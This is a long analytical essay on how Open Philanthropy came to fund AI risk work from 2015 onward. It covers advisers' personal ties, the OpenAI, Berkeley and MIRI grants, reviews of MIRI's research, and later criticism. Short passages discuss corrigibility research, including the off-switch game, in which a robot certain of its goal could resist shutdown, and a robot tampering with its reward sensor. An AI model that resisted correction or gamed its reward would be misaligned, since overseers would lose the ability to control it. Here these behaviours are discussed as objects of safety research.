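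This is hard to reconcile with *Hits-Based Giving*, where he had written five months earlier that he and many of his staff had "many social ties" in the community. Perhaps he counted friendships with colleagues as professional, or did not count AI researchers as members, but either way the memoir plays down the ties.

His "relatively minor" judgment was also about why he had warmed to effective altruists, not why he expected transformative AI within 20 years. On timing, he gave his friends a much larger role, acknowledging that different answers from them could have greatly lowered his estimate. The 2016 ranking depended on that estimate, so three friends and the few researchers they worked with could have changed AI's place in it.

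Karnofsky's picture of the field came largely from the same circle. Friends in San Francisco told him how little their colleagues had thought about the risks, and gave him the impression that some avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. Amodei helped judge the credentials of the people who signed the 2015 open letter, and he and Steinhardt approved some paragraphs of the 2015 background study before Karnofsky's team published it.

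If these friends were wrong about their field, the error would have affected several parts of the case. A reader could mistake those parts for independent evidence, though they came largely from the same few people.

The source of a claim mattered to Karnofsky. Jaan Tallinn told him by phone in May 2011 that AI developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues" (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*), but Karnofsky still believed that experts had a good rebuttal they hadn't published. He began to change his mind two years later, when his friends told him much the same thing.

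He had a good reason to treat them differently. Tallinn was a MIRI donor describing a profession that wasn't his own, while the friends worked in AI or knew it well, and at least two of them had argued against MIRI. But he also trusted them because he had spent so much time with them. Without those friendships, he would probably have taken longer to accept that the experts had no hidden rebuttal.

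Liking people was not enough to persuade Karnofsky, though. He had known Shulman and enjoyed the blogs since 2007, but he still published a long attack on MIRI in 2012.

### The echo chamber

Karnofsky himself warned in *Hits-Based Giving* of an "echo chamber", in which people who see an issue the same way reinforce each other and miss the counterarguments. He admitted that it could be hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it.

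He replied that avoiding the danger completely would mean giving up too much. If a few projects produce most of the good, a funder shouldn't ignore ideas from the people whose values and thinking it most respects. Some of those people were friends who lived with him. He did not want a rule that barred friends from advising him or seeking grants.

That is a good defence of listening to friends, but it does not justify accepting their probabilities. A funder that bets on unlikely successes needs unbiased estimates more than a cautious one does. His example of a risky grant had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, or 500 in expectation. If a funder's friends are too optimistic and the true chance is 2%, the grant prevents only 100 deaths in expectation. The funder would also be slow to discover the error from failed grants. Ten such grants would all fail 35% of the time if each had a 10%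 chance of success, and 82% of the time if each had a 2% chance, so ten failures in a row would be only weak evidence that the estimates were too optimistic.

Karnofsky also described five safeguards for Open Philanthropy. Applied to the AI decision, they worked unevenly:

- Staff should disclose their relationships to decision-makers. Karnofsky went further and told the public that his main advisers on timing were friends.
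- They should look hard for opposing views. His team did this in its 25 conversations with outside researchers.
- They should understand the most important issues themselves, where practical. On timing Karnofsky could not fully do this. He wrote that his own ideas about which human abilities would be hard to reproduce were "far behind" those of his advisers.
- They should ask how their relationships might be distorting their judgment. Nobody outside can check how well they did.
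- They should consult staff without such relationships. Neither May post describes anyone doing so. Berger had ranked AI below two other risks in 2014, and his opinion in 2016 would have been useful to readers.

Karnofsky's selection of advisers was another source of bias, separate from loyalty. He needed people who knew the latest AI research and would spend months on speculative questions that were unlikely to help their careers. People willing to do that probably already thought advanced AI might come soon, so even honest advisers with no personal tie to him could have given him higher estimates than the field as a whole would have. In hindsight the group's figure looks too low, so this bias did not lead him to exaggerate, but he could not have known that in 2016.

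Open Philanthropy later had stricter rules for grants. According to its public summary, its conflict-of-interest policy requires staff who investigate grants to list close friends, partners, former employers and other relevant ties, and to update the list at least once a year. Open Philanthropy's lawyers can then call for an independent reviewer or take the staff member off the investigation. These rules would have mattered for a grant to a friend's employer, but would have done little about Karnofsky's reliance on his friends for a forecast.

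### The OpenAI grant

The ties became most visible in March 2017, ten months after the AI announcement, when Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years. The annual sum was about one and a half times the estimated spending of the whole AI safety field in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

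The money was a gift, with no share of ownership in return. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he and another director would oversee its work on safety and governance. He also planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence. It expected a few leading AI research organisations to largely determine how safety research developed, and it thought close involvement with one of them would do more good than another research grant. It thought OpenAI could be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It also preferred not to provide most of any organisation's budget, and OpenAI had plenty of other funding.

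OpenAI at first stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might be dangerous, because it could be important to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 OpenAI had said that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

These reasons are coherent and could have convinced someone without friends at OpenAI, but the advisers were involved at several points. Open Philanthropy identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading organisations of the right kind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", two of whom worked at OpenAI. The 20-year horizon also came largely from the advisers. Open Philanthropy counted the existing informal relationships in the grant's favour because it thought they would make communication easier.

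Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, so readers could take them into account. But disclosure doesn't remove bias, and Open Philanthropy did not describe any review of the grant by someone independent of both sides. The grant came too late to have influenced the 2016 decision. It also doesn't show that the ties were equally close in 2016, because Open Philanthropy didn't say when the engagement happened or when Amodei and Christiano moved in.

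### How writing built the network

The influence of Karnofsky's friends can't be fully separated from that of books and blogs, because such writing had helped create the community where he met those friends. The people he met in 2007 read Overcoming Bias and referred him to Bostrom's essay. Less Wrong later gave many of the same people a place to discuss charity, and its readers became part of GiveWell's audience.

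MIRI's arguments failed to persuade Karnofsky in 2012, but they had persuaded Tallinn, who went on to co-found the Future of Life Institute. The institute held the 2015 conference that helped change Karnofsky's mind. Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011 that MIRI was the first group to draw his attention to the problem of AI's goals. He knew little of its research and thought that pointing out the problem was by far its most important contribution. He did not say whether he had first met MIRI's arguments in print or in conversation.

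Christiano also had an early connection with MIRI. At the October 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser reported that "Paul", evidently Christiano, was developing mathematics from a MIRI workshop the year before. Muehlhauser was also starting a reading group with some of the workshop participants on the nearly finished draft of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's book was circulating in this network, and Karnofsky had heard about it, more than eight months before it went on sale.

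Yudkowsky and Bostrom deserve only part of the credit for the network. Karnofsky met his three main advisers through GiveWell as well as effective altruism, so his own organisation's work had also drawn them to him. The friendships then led to more writing, including the advisers' unpublished list of open problems and, at least in part, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Without the blogs, Karnofsky could still have moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on AI, but he would have been much less likely to find several who would discuss the technology's distant future with him for months. Yet he had known the main arguments since 2007 without acting on them. After 2013, his friends told him what AI researchers thought about those arguments and what machine learning might soon be able to do, neither of which he could have learned from the essays that had brought the community together.

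## What do the first grants show about which ideas the funder accepted?

Karnofsky's posts and memoir describe what he believed had persuaded him, and the first grants show which ideas he and his colleagues were willing to pay for. Three of the early grants have detailed public writeups. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 for a research competition at the Future of Life Institute in August 2015, then $5,555,550 for a new centre at Berkeley and $500,000 to MIRI in August 2016.

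These sums are hard to compare because the grants lasted for different periods and the recipients had different amounts of other funding. The published reasons are more informative, and suggest that Open Philanthropy accepted MIRI's statement of the value alignment problem, doubted MIRI's approach to it, and preferred to have mainstream academics work on it. Staff of each grantee read the writeup before publication, which may have softened the criticism, so the harsh passages about MIRI that remained are probably sincere.

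### Joining Musk's competition

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about $6 million of Elon Musk's gift on the first round of its competition. Howie Lempel, then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first applications with Amodei's help, and they concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Around May 2015 Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. It set the exact sum at the review panel's meeting in late June, choosing enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

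The extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk had required the institute to spend $2 million in each of three years, but some projects lasted only one or two. A one-year project could draw only on the first year's money, so choosing any short projects would have left part of the institute's budget unspent. Lempel helped redesign the budgets of about ten of the projects.

Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition mainly to help build a field. It knew of no earlier competition that explicitly offered grants for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it worried that talented applicants would lose interest in the subject if the institute rejected them. It thought it was too early to know which research would matter, so it welcomed a variety of projects. The 37 winners included work on learning human preferences from behaviour, on AI systems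 that explain their decisions, on autonomous weapons and on the economic effects of AI. One of the grants went to a MIRI researcher.

This grant is therefore weak evidence that the funder accepted any particular technical idea. It fits better with the view, which Karnofsky and Amodei had defended against Yudkowsky in 2013, that it was relatively easy to get capable researchers to do useful safety work.

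Amodei influenced which projects won grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and 10 did, probably only because of him. Four of the 10 won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either failed or were withdrawn. Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that he had improved the selection. But Amodei sat on the panel, so its approval was not an independent check on his judgment.

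Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its own money had achieved. About eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. If the grant paid for exactly these eight, it cost about $148,000 per project. Without the grant, the institute might still have funded some of them by cutting other grants.

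Dewey judged four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine more promising enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding itself, though he had not studied them in depth. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy would probably not have wanted to fund the six projects on policy and strategy. Dewey had helped run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, so he was partly reviewing his own work.

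The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from the whole programme. Open Philanthropy thought its effect on these totals was probably small, since the competition would have gone ahead without it. Lempel believed the results had justified the money but was less sure they had justified his time.

The competition gave one reason to doubt the plan to recruit mainstream academics. It left Open Philanthropy more worried that researchers would mention AI safety in proposals for work they would have done anyway. Many of the grants were also tiny, averaging around $60,000 a year, which is less than one graduate student costs. A large grant to an academic who already cared about the risks could avoid both problems.

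### An academic home at Berkeley

Stuart Russell was the obvious candidate because he had publicly agreed with the central worry in *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of. He also had a good reputation and explained the subject well. Staff had discussed funding him several times before, but the talks about a new centre became concrete only after Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority for 2016, so this grant was a fairly direct result of that decision.

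The money was to support the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI over five years. Open Philanthropy expected the centre to give curious researchers a place to learn about AI safety and to let those already working on it spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of AI research.

Open Philanthropy's unfinished study of how philanthropists build fields had suggested that new academic centres were very common in successful efforts. This is weak evidence for founding one, because centres may have been just as common in unsuccessful efforts. If 80% of both groups had centres, knowing that an effort had one would not help a funder predict whether it would succeed.

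The case that Russell needed the money was stronger. He thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. His other grants included about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because it was months away and the competition was stiff.

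Staff recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50% chance that in two years both of two conditions would hold: the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year, and at least one relevant technical adviser would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The grant supplied only about $1.1 million a year, so the centre would need other money to reach $2 million.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the outcome for Berkeley, which is not on the public grant pages. *Internal Forecasts* explains that Open Philanthropy records such predictions so that it can check them later, and *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reviews their accuracy.

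Indirect evidence suggests that the centre did well, though perhaps not by the deadline. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell 2020) lists nine faculty investigators, roughly 25 doctoral students and five staff. At more than $60,000 a year each, the students alone would cost over $1.5 million a year, although some may have had other funding. The centre also published at leading AI conferences. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a five-year grant that now stands at $11,955,246. The centre therefore probably met the condition about reputation, but these figures are too late to show whether it was spending $2 million a year by August 2018.

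Even a clear success would show only that the centre had grown and was respected, because the forecast did not cover whether its research would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy also did not describe any review of Russell's papers, although it was about to review MIRI's in great detail.

### Five results for review

MIRI had shifted in 2013 from publicising AI risk to doing mathematical research. *MIRI update and fundraising case* lists three aims for this research: making AI systems stable and reliable, giving them better approximations of human values, and reducing the danger from systems that fall short. According to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, the first aim offered the most questions that researchers could already tackle. That aim was the main subject of Agent Foundations, MIRI's programme on how an ideal reasoning system should work.

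Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. For example, nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that it is a 7 must be either 0 or 1, because mathematics already fixes the answer, but a sensible person would put it at about one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory that allows such estimates and keeps them consistent.

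The other result was about reflective reasoning. Suppose a program must prove that a new version of itself is safe before installing it. Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove that a copy that reasons exactly as it does is safe. MIRI's paper instead arranged the assumptions in levels. A program with ten levels can check a successor with nine, which can check one with eight, and so on. The paper also describes tools for this, built in existing proof-checking software.

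Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, divided the internal reviews of the first four results, and two of them reviewed each result. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote external reviews of the same four. The fifth result was still secret, so MIRI presented it only to Dewey and Christiano. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole programme. The advisers then met for a day with him, Beckstead and Karnofsky.

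This was a serious effort, but the choice of results may have disadvantaged MIRI. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to learn what an additional employee might contribute and partly because Christiano had collaborated on some older work. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had also suggested a paper that was not among the five chosen. He thought it had at least a 40% chance of impressing outside reviewers, a better chance than he gave any of the four they read.

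### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the paper on self-checking programs. In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert called that paper an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The expert also noted that the authors had not yet tried their method on a real program that updates itself.

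Reviewers were much more critical of a paper on predicting computations whose answers arrive late. The delays can make learning almost impossible. If the answer to question n arrives after a delay of eⁿ steps, only 13 answers have come in after a million steps. MIRI's algorithm could still eventually match the best available predictor, but only under strong assumptions. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another thought a junior professor would need a couple of weeks to derive them, and a month or two to write a correct proof, because MIRI's proof had gaps.

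The third published set of reviews covered a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One outsider pointed out that the method takes an enormous amount of time to run, and that its user can't tell how far an early answer is from the final one. An adviser made a similar objection about safety, arguing that a guarantee that a system will eventually reason well is of little help in predicting what a real system will do, since it thinks for a limited time and then acts. The adviser preferred work such as a recent fix for a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well things will go.

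The outsiders helped judge how much progress MIRI had made, but only the advisers and Dewey assessed whether the research would reduce the danger from AI. That is a weakness because the four advisers, though well qualified to compare MIRI's approach with the main alternative, were hardly neutral. They had published that alternative, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in June.

The advisers did not all agree about the paper on self-checking programs. One found it about as promising as the research in typical proposals to the Future of Life Institute. Another found it less promising than usual, partly because people might build "tool AIs" that are not agents. Karnofsky had raised the same objection to MIRI in 2012, but had since come to doubt it.

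The advisers agreed strongly that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if people developed transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. Karnofsky had ranked AI so high largely because transformative AI might arrive in that period, so the reasoning that made AI a top priority also made MIRI's mathematics look less useful. If advanced AI were a century away and worked on different principles, basic theory would be more likely to help, but AI risk would be less urgent.

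Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. The comparison is rough, since it covers a selection of papers rather than everything MIRI did. Based on the review, Open Philanthropy refused a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

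### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published the answers. These were his probabilities for the outside reviewers' verdicts:

| Subject of the paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for mathematical statements | 20% | 60% | 20% | Both reviewers unimpressed |
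| Predictions with late answers | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two negative reviews |
| Approximate algorithms (unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews, including the advisers' |
| Programs that check their successors | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very positive review |

Soares predicted correctly that most reviewers would not be enthusiastic, but he gave the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good verdict. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious errors. After one reviewer found gaps in the proof about late answers, Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

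MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for much longer discussions. If that is true, the reviews are weak evidence about its progress. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time when MIRI had made real progress and 95% of the time when it had not, someone who started out 50% confident of progress should drop only to about 46% after a bad review. But an organisation that expects experts to dislike its good and bad work equally gives outsiders almost no way to tell them apart. Karnofsky had faced the same problem in 2011, when he asked MIRI to prove its abilities by building something useful.

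Yudkowsky had offered a reason to expect such reviews. He thought that the techniques that eventually make AI safe would have very simple cores, which a reviewer would dismiss as obvious, and that complicated proofs were a sign that researchers were still confused. He may be right, since many useful ideas look obvious in hindsight. If he is, the difficulty of a proof is a poor measure of its value, but Open Philanthropy had asked outsiders how hard the results would be to reproduce.

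In its public response, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed that the two papers on logical uncertainty were not compelling by themselves. They interested him because their methods seemed incompatible. One method kept probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never added up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, such as the fact that each digit appears about equally often in π. Attempts to combine them had led to logical induction, the secret fifth result, which MIRI considered much more important.

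Soares thought his real disagreement with the advisers was about two other questions. He was more pessimistic than they were about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first. The review could not have settled either question, because neither depends on the quality of a proof.

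### Why Open Philanthropy still paid MIRI

Open Philanthropy could have justified giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 because that sum best reflected its mixed opinion, and it saw a strong chance of renewing the grant. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the great deal of time its senior staff had spent on the review.

The most revealing reason for the grant was MIRI's past work. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with an important part in "publicizing and sharpening" the value alignment problem, though it did not claim that MIRI was the first to discuss dangers from AI. It knew of detailed public writing by MIRI on the problem from as early as 2001, when it believed very few other people were paying attention. The advisers and the people deciding on the grant generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support in recognition of this work.

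Recognizing past work is an odd reason for a grant, because the money cannot change what MIRI wrote in 2001. Open Philanthropy also thought that because MIRI had done good in ways the funder would have found hard to predict, it might do so again. MIRI had also helped start the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and SPARC, a summer programme. Open Philanthropy was funding both by then.

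In the writeup, Open Philanthropy also named its staff's years of informal talks with MIRI as one reason it began to study AI risk and later made it a focus area. That statement is better evidence of MIRI's influence than anything in the May post, which hardly mentions MIRI. It refers to conversations rather than essays, but people at MIRI presumably made many of the same arguments in both.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it doubted its own verdict on the research. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about it. If MIRI was right, its work could be extremely valuable, and other funders were unlikely to pay for it. Open Philanthropy also wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. It thought MIRI assigned an unusually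 high probability to catastrophic accidents, and though it did not share that view, it valued having people in the field who held it.

Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with making the alignment problem clear, but seriously faulted it for putting off some of the people best able to work on it. It thought MIRI had often described the problem in ways that made mainstream researchers more dismissive of it, or afraid that others would associate them with MIRI. Both judgments help to explain why Open Philanthropy wanted a respected professor to present the same problem.

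### Eleven times as much for Berkeley

The Berkeley grant was about eleven times as large as MIRI's, but it covered five years and MIRI's covered one, so the annual amounts were much closer, at about $1.1 million and $500,000. MIRI could have used more, so the gap reflects a preference on Open Philanthropy's part. Russell could also have used more, since he hoped eventually to spend several times what he received.

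Russell had chosen the same problem as MIRI, so his choice of problem does not explain why Open Philanthropy preferred Berkeley. Value alignment headed his centre's list of topics, and his researchers took up at least one problem that MIRI had helped to define. Soares and his colleagues had written about "corrigibility", which means designing an AI system that does not resist people who want to correct it or switch it off. In 2017 Russell and three colleagues offered a partial solution in "The off-switch game".

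The idea is to make the machine uncertain about what its owner wants. Suppose a robot assigns an action a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot leaves the off switch working, and the owner uses it only when the action would be harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot lets the owner decide. But if it is wrongly certain that the action is good, the expected value is 10 either way, and it gains nothing by deferring. Russell acknowledged that such a robot could still resist being switched off.

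A mainstream group had turned one of MIRI's problems into a small mathematical game and published it at a leading AI conference. This was roughly the kind of progress Open Philanthropy had hoped for when it backed the centre. By 2020 Russell was also planning work on "embedded agency", the question of how a machine should reason about a world that contains the machine. This was one of MIRI's main subjects, so Berkeley's interests were closer to Agent Foundations than the two 2016 reviews might suggest.

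In its smaller 2016 grants, Open Philanthropy again backed people without accepting all of their plans. It gave the Future of Life Institute another $100,000 for general support. It had been impressed by the Puerto Rico conference, but doubted that the institute's news service would improve press coverage or that its planned campaign against investment in nuclear weapons would change policy. Open Philanthropy also made a grant to Robin Hanson, an economist who had written about the future of AI and debated Yudkowsky about it. Berkeley's grant made up about 90% of the money in the three 2016 grants whose amounts are given here.

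Open Philanthropy justified the three main grants by the need for a field of AI risk research, the reputations of the people involved and its advisers' judgment of their work, without appealing to *Superintelligence*.

### More money for MIRI, with the same doubts

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, and said it would need a stronger case for the research or some other new achievement to continue its support after that. But in October 2017, before the two years were up, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere.

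The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as a machine learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation in the field, cared about AI safety, and was rated highly by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. It had previously found nobody with those qualifications who was nearly as excited about MIRI's technical work.

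One enthusiast is weak evidence if a funder keeps looking until it finds one. If each suitable researcher had a 10% chance of loving the work, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast among ten would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked. But it concluded only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, and most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. That chance could be enough to justify a grant from a funder that accepts many failures in the hope of a few great successes.

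Open Philanthropy also had a reason unrelated to the research for keeping its first grant to MIRI small. It had made so few grants in the field by 2016 that a large one could have looked like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. By late 2017 it had made several more and worried less about this.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy changed how it set the size of its grants to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. A committee on support for effective altruism set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy's view of the basic arguments for and against MIRI had changed little. In 2020 it gave MIRI another $7,703,750.

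By the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI about $14.6 million in general support. It had given the Berkeley centre about $5.8 million, including a $200,000 supplement to the original grant, and another $705,000 to a separate nonprofit that worked with the centre. The large renewal of 2021 put Berkeley ahead again, bringing its direct grants to about $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy never announced that it had changed its mind about Agent Foundations, and MIRI's larger total for 2016 to 2020 does not by itself show that MIRI's mathematics had persuaded it.

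## How has the decision turned out, and what do its critics say?

In May 2016 Karnofsky had promised a formal review of the decision in about a year, but in early 2017 he published a few paragraphs on it in his annual progress post. He still considered AI risk "highly promising" and kept all of Dewey's time on it, and part of Beckstead's, Helen Toner's and his own. He thought his team was much better informed than a year earlier, but could not yet point to any "tangible impact".

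His figures for 2016 allow a comparison with the other main causes:

| Cause | Grants recommended in 2016 | Results by early 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | About $11 million | None yet |
| Biosecurity | A little over $21 million | None yet |
| Criminal justice reform | About $20 million | A grantee expected a new Illinois law to cut the prison population by about 3,000 |
| Farm animal welfare | About $15 million | Companies' cage-free pledges, which should benefit over 250 million hens a year |

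Of the four, AI got the most time from senior staff and the least money, which fits the plan to lay groundwork first. Besides Berkeley and MIRI, the main recipients were the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms ($2.4 million) and Bostrom's institute at Oxford (about $2 million).

Karnofsky had expected "major opportunity costs", but he later reported that the AI work had not forced his team to cut or suspend any other top-priority work. The team spent less time than planned on lower priorities, such as cost-effectiveness estimates and the history of philanthropy. The separation from GiveWell had also taken longer than expected, and he did not work out how much of the shortfall was due to AI.

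The review was a weak test of the decision, showing little more than that Karnofsky still believed in the cause. He had not said in advance what results would make him lower the ranking, and he did not revisit the three criteria or the 10% estimate. A year was also too short for field building to show much. He guessed that AI grants in 2017 would be broadly similar in size to those in 2016, but the OpenAI grant alone was nearly three times the 2016 total.

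### From $11 million to $1 billion

Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about 90 times what it recommended for AI in 2016. It committed $352 million in August 2026. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution.

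AI's share of the giving has grown too. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the funder was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. If both forecasts hold, AI will receive about half of that money, up from roughly a tenth in 2016.

Grantmaking has also become much faster. In 2016 Karnofsky and Tuna both had to approve every recommendation, but a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Open Philanthropy approved $10 million for an institute run by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Open Philanthropy's staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and on that view a grant delayed by a year loses much of its value. But faster approval leaves less time to notice that an investigator is relying too heavily on friends.

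Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024. The following year he joined Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei runs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. By then he had married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Berger, who had ranked AI third among catastrophic risks in 2014, is now Open Philanthropy's chief executive.

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it made the change because it aims to help more donors give well, not only Moskovitz and Tuna. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures.

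### What insiders say now

Berger has added the most to the record. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that he had always been glad his colleagues worked on AI but was "initially skeptical" that the work was as important or tractable as they thought. This agrees with his 2014 ranking. He did not say when his doubts ended, but he spent most of his time at the funder on other causes. He also wrote that he had started each of the last few years expecting, on some level, that rapid AI progress would probably slow. These admissions are probably true, because he had little to gain from making them in 2026, when the sceptics looked wrong. His initial scepticism suggests that Karnofsky put AI first without having convinced one of his most senior colleagues.

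Other recollections are less exact. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recalled that the 10% estimate "felt very bold at the time" and rested partly on the pace of AI progress. They left out the private discussions with three friends, to which Karnofsky had given the most weight. Some people close to the funder were expecting advanced AI sooner, though the estimate may have felt bold to most readers in 2016.

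In his interview with Smith, Berger summarised the original reasoning as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". This summary leaves out Karnofsky's distinction between his 10% estimate and the tiny probabilities of Pascal's Mugging. Karnofsky thought that distinction made the argument respectable.

Berger also wrote that Open Philanthropy "jumpstarted" the field from 2015. That gives the organization too much credit for 2015, when Musk's gift came first and Open Philanthropy only enlarged a competition that would have happened anyway. The word describes the years from 2016 on much better.

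The donors' role in the decision is still unclear. When Moskovitz spoke publicly about AI in November 2026, he was explaining his investment in Anthropic, not the 2016 decision.

Open Philanthropy later examined its premises in depth. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described the team he joined in 2019, which investigated and documented the main beliefs behind the funder's choice of causes. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". This work was appropriate, since Karnofsky had admitted in 2016 that much of his case was undocumented. But it came more than two years after the 2016 decision, and the people doing it worked for an organisation that had already committed to one answer.

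### Were the classic arguments too thin?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, made the best-known criticism of this kind from inside the effective altruism community, first in a 2018 talk and then at greater length in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He thought Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments had persuaded many people to change careers, although few people had examined those arguments closely. He had three main objections.

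First, the arguments tend to assume that one system leaps far ahead of everything else, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. If many systems improve gradually, people will see smaller failures first and can learn from them, and no single system is likely to gain a decisive lead.

Second, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. That may be true of possible machines, but we can infer little from it about the ones developers will build. In machine learning, the training that makes a system capable also shapes its goals. A cleaning robot that damages furniture is bad at cleaning, so its makers will keep training it before they sell it.

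His third objection was to the claim that most possible goals would lead a powerful machine to do harm. He argued that engineers don't pick goals at random. Very few of the possible ways to arrange a pile of bricks make a house, but builders still build houses.

Garfinkel criticized the quality of the reasoning, but he did not conclude that AI was safe. He still thought the subject deserved more work than it was getting.

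Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Karnofsky's May 2016 case. He had said a catastrophic accident was not very likely, he gave much of his attention to misuse, and his broad definition of transformative AI didn't require any one system to leap ahead. His example of a robot that tampers with its reward sensor also applies if AI progresses gradually.

The criticism does more to undermine Karnofsky's inference in 2014 and 2015, when he took the weakness of AI researchers' objections as a sign that no strong ones existed. A few years later, Garfinkel found serious gaps in Bostrom's reasoning using arguments that anyone could have made in 2014. The early critics had apparently not spent long enough on the subject to find these gaps, so their failure was poor evidence that the reasoning was sound.

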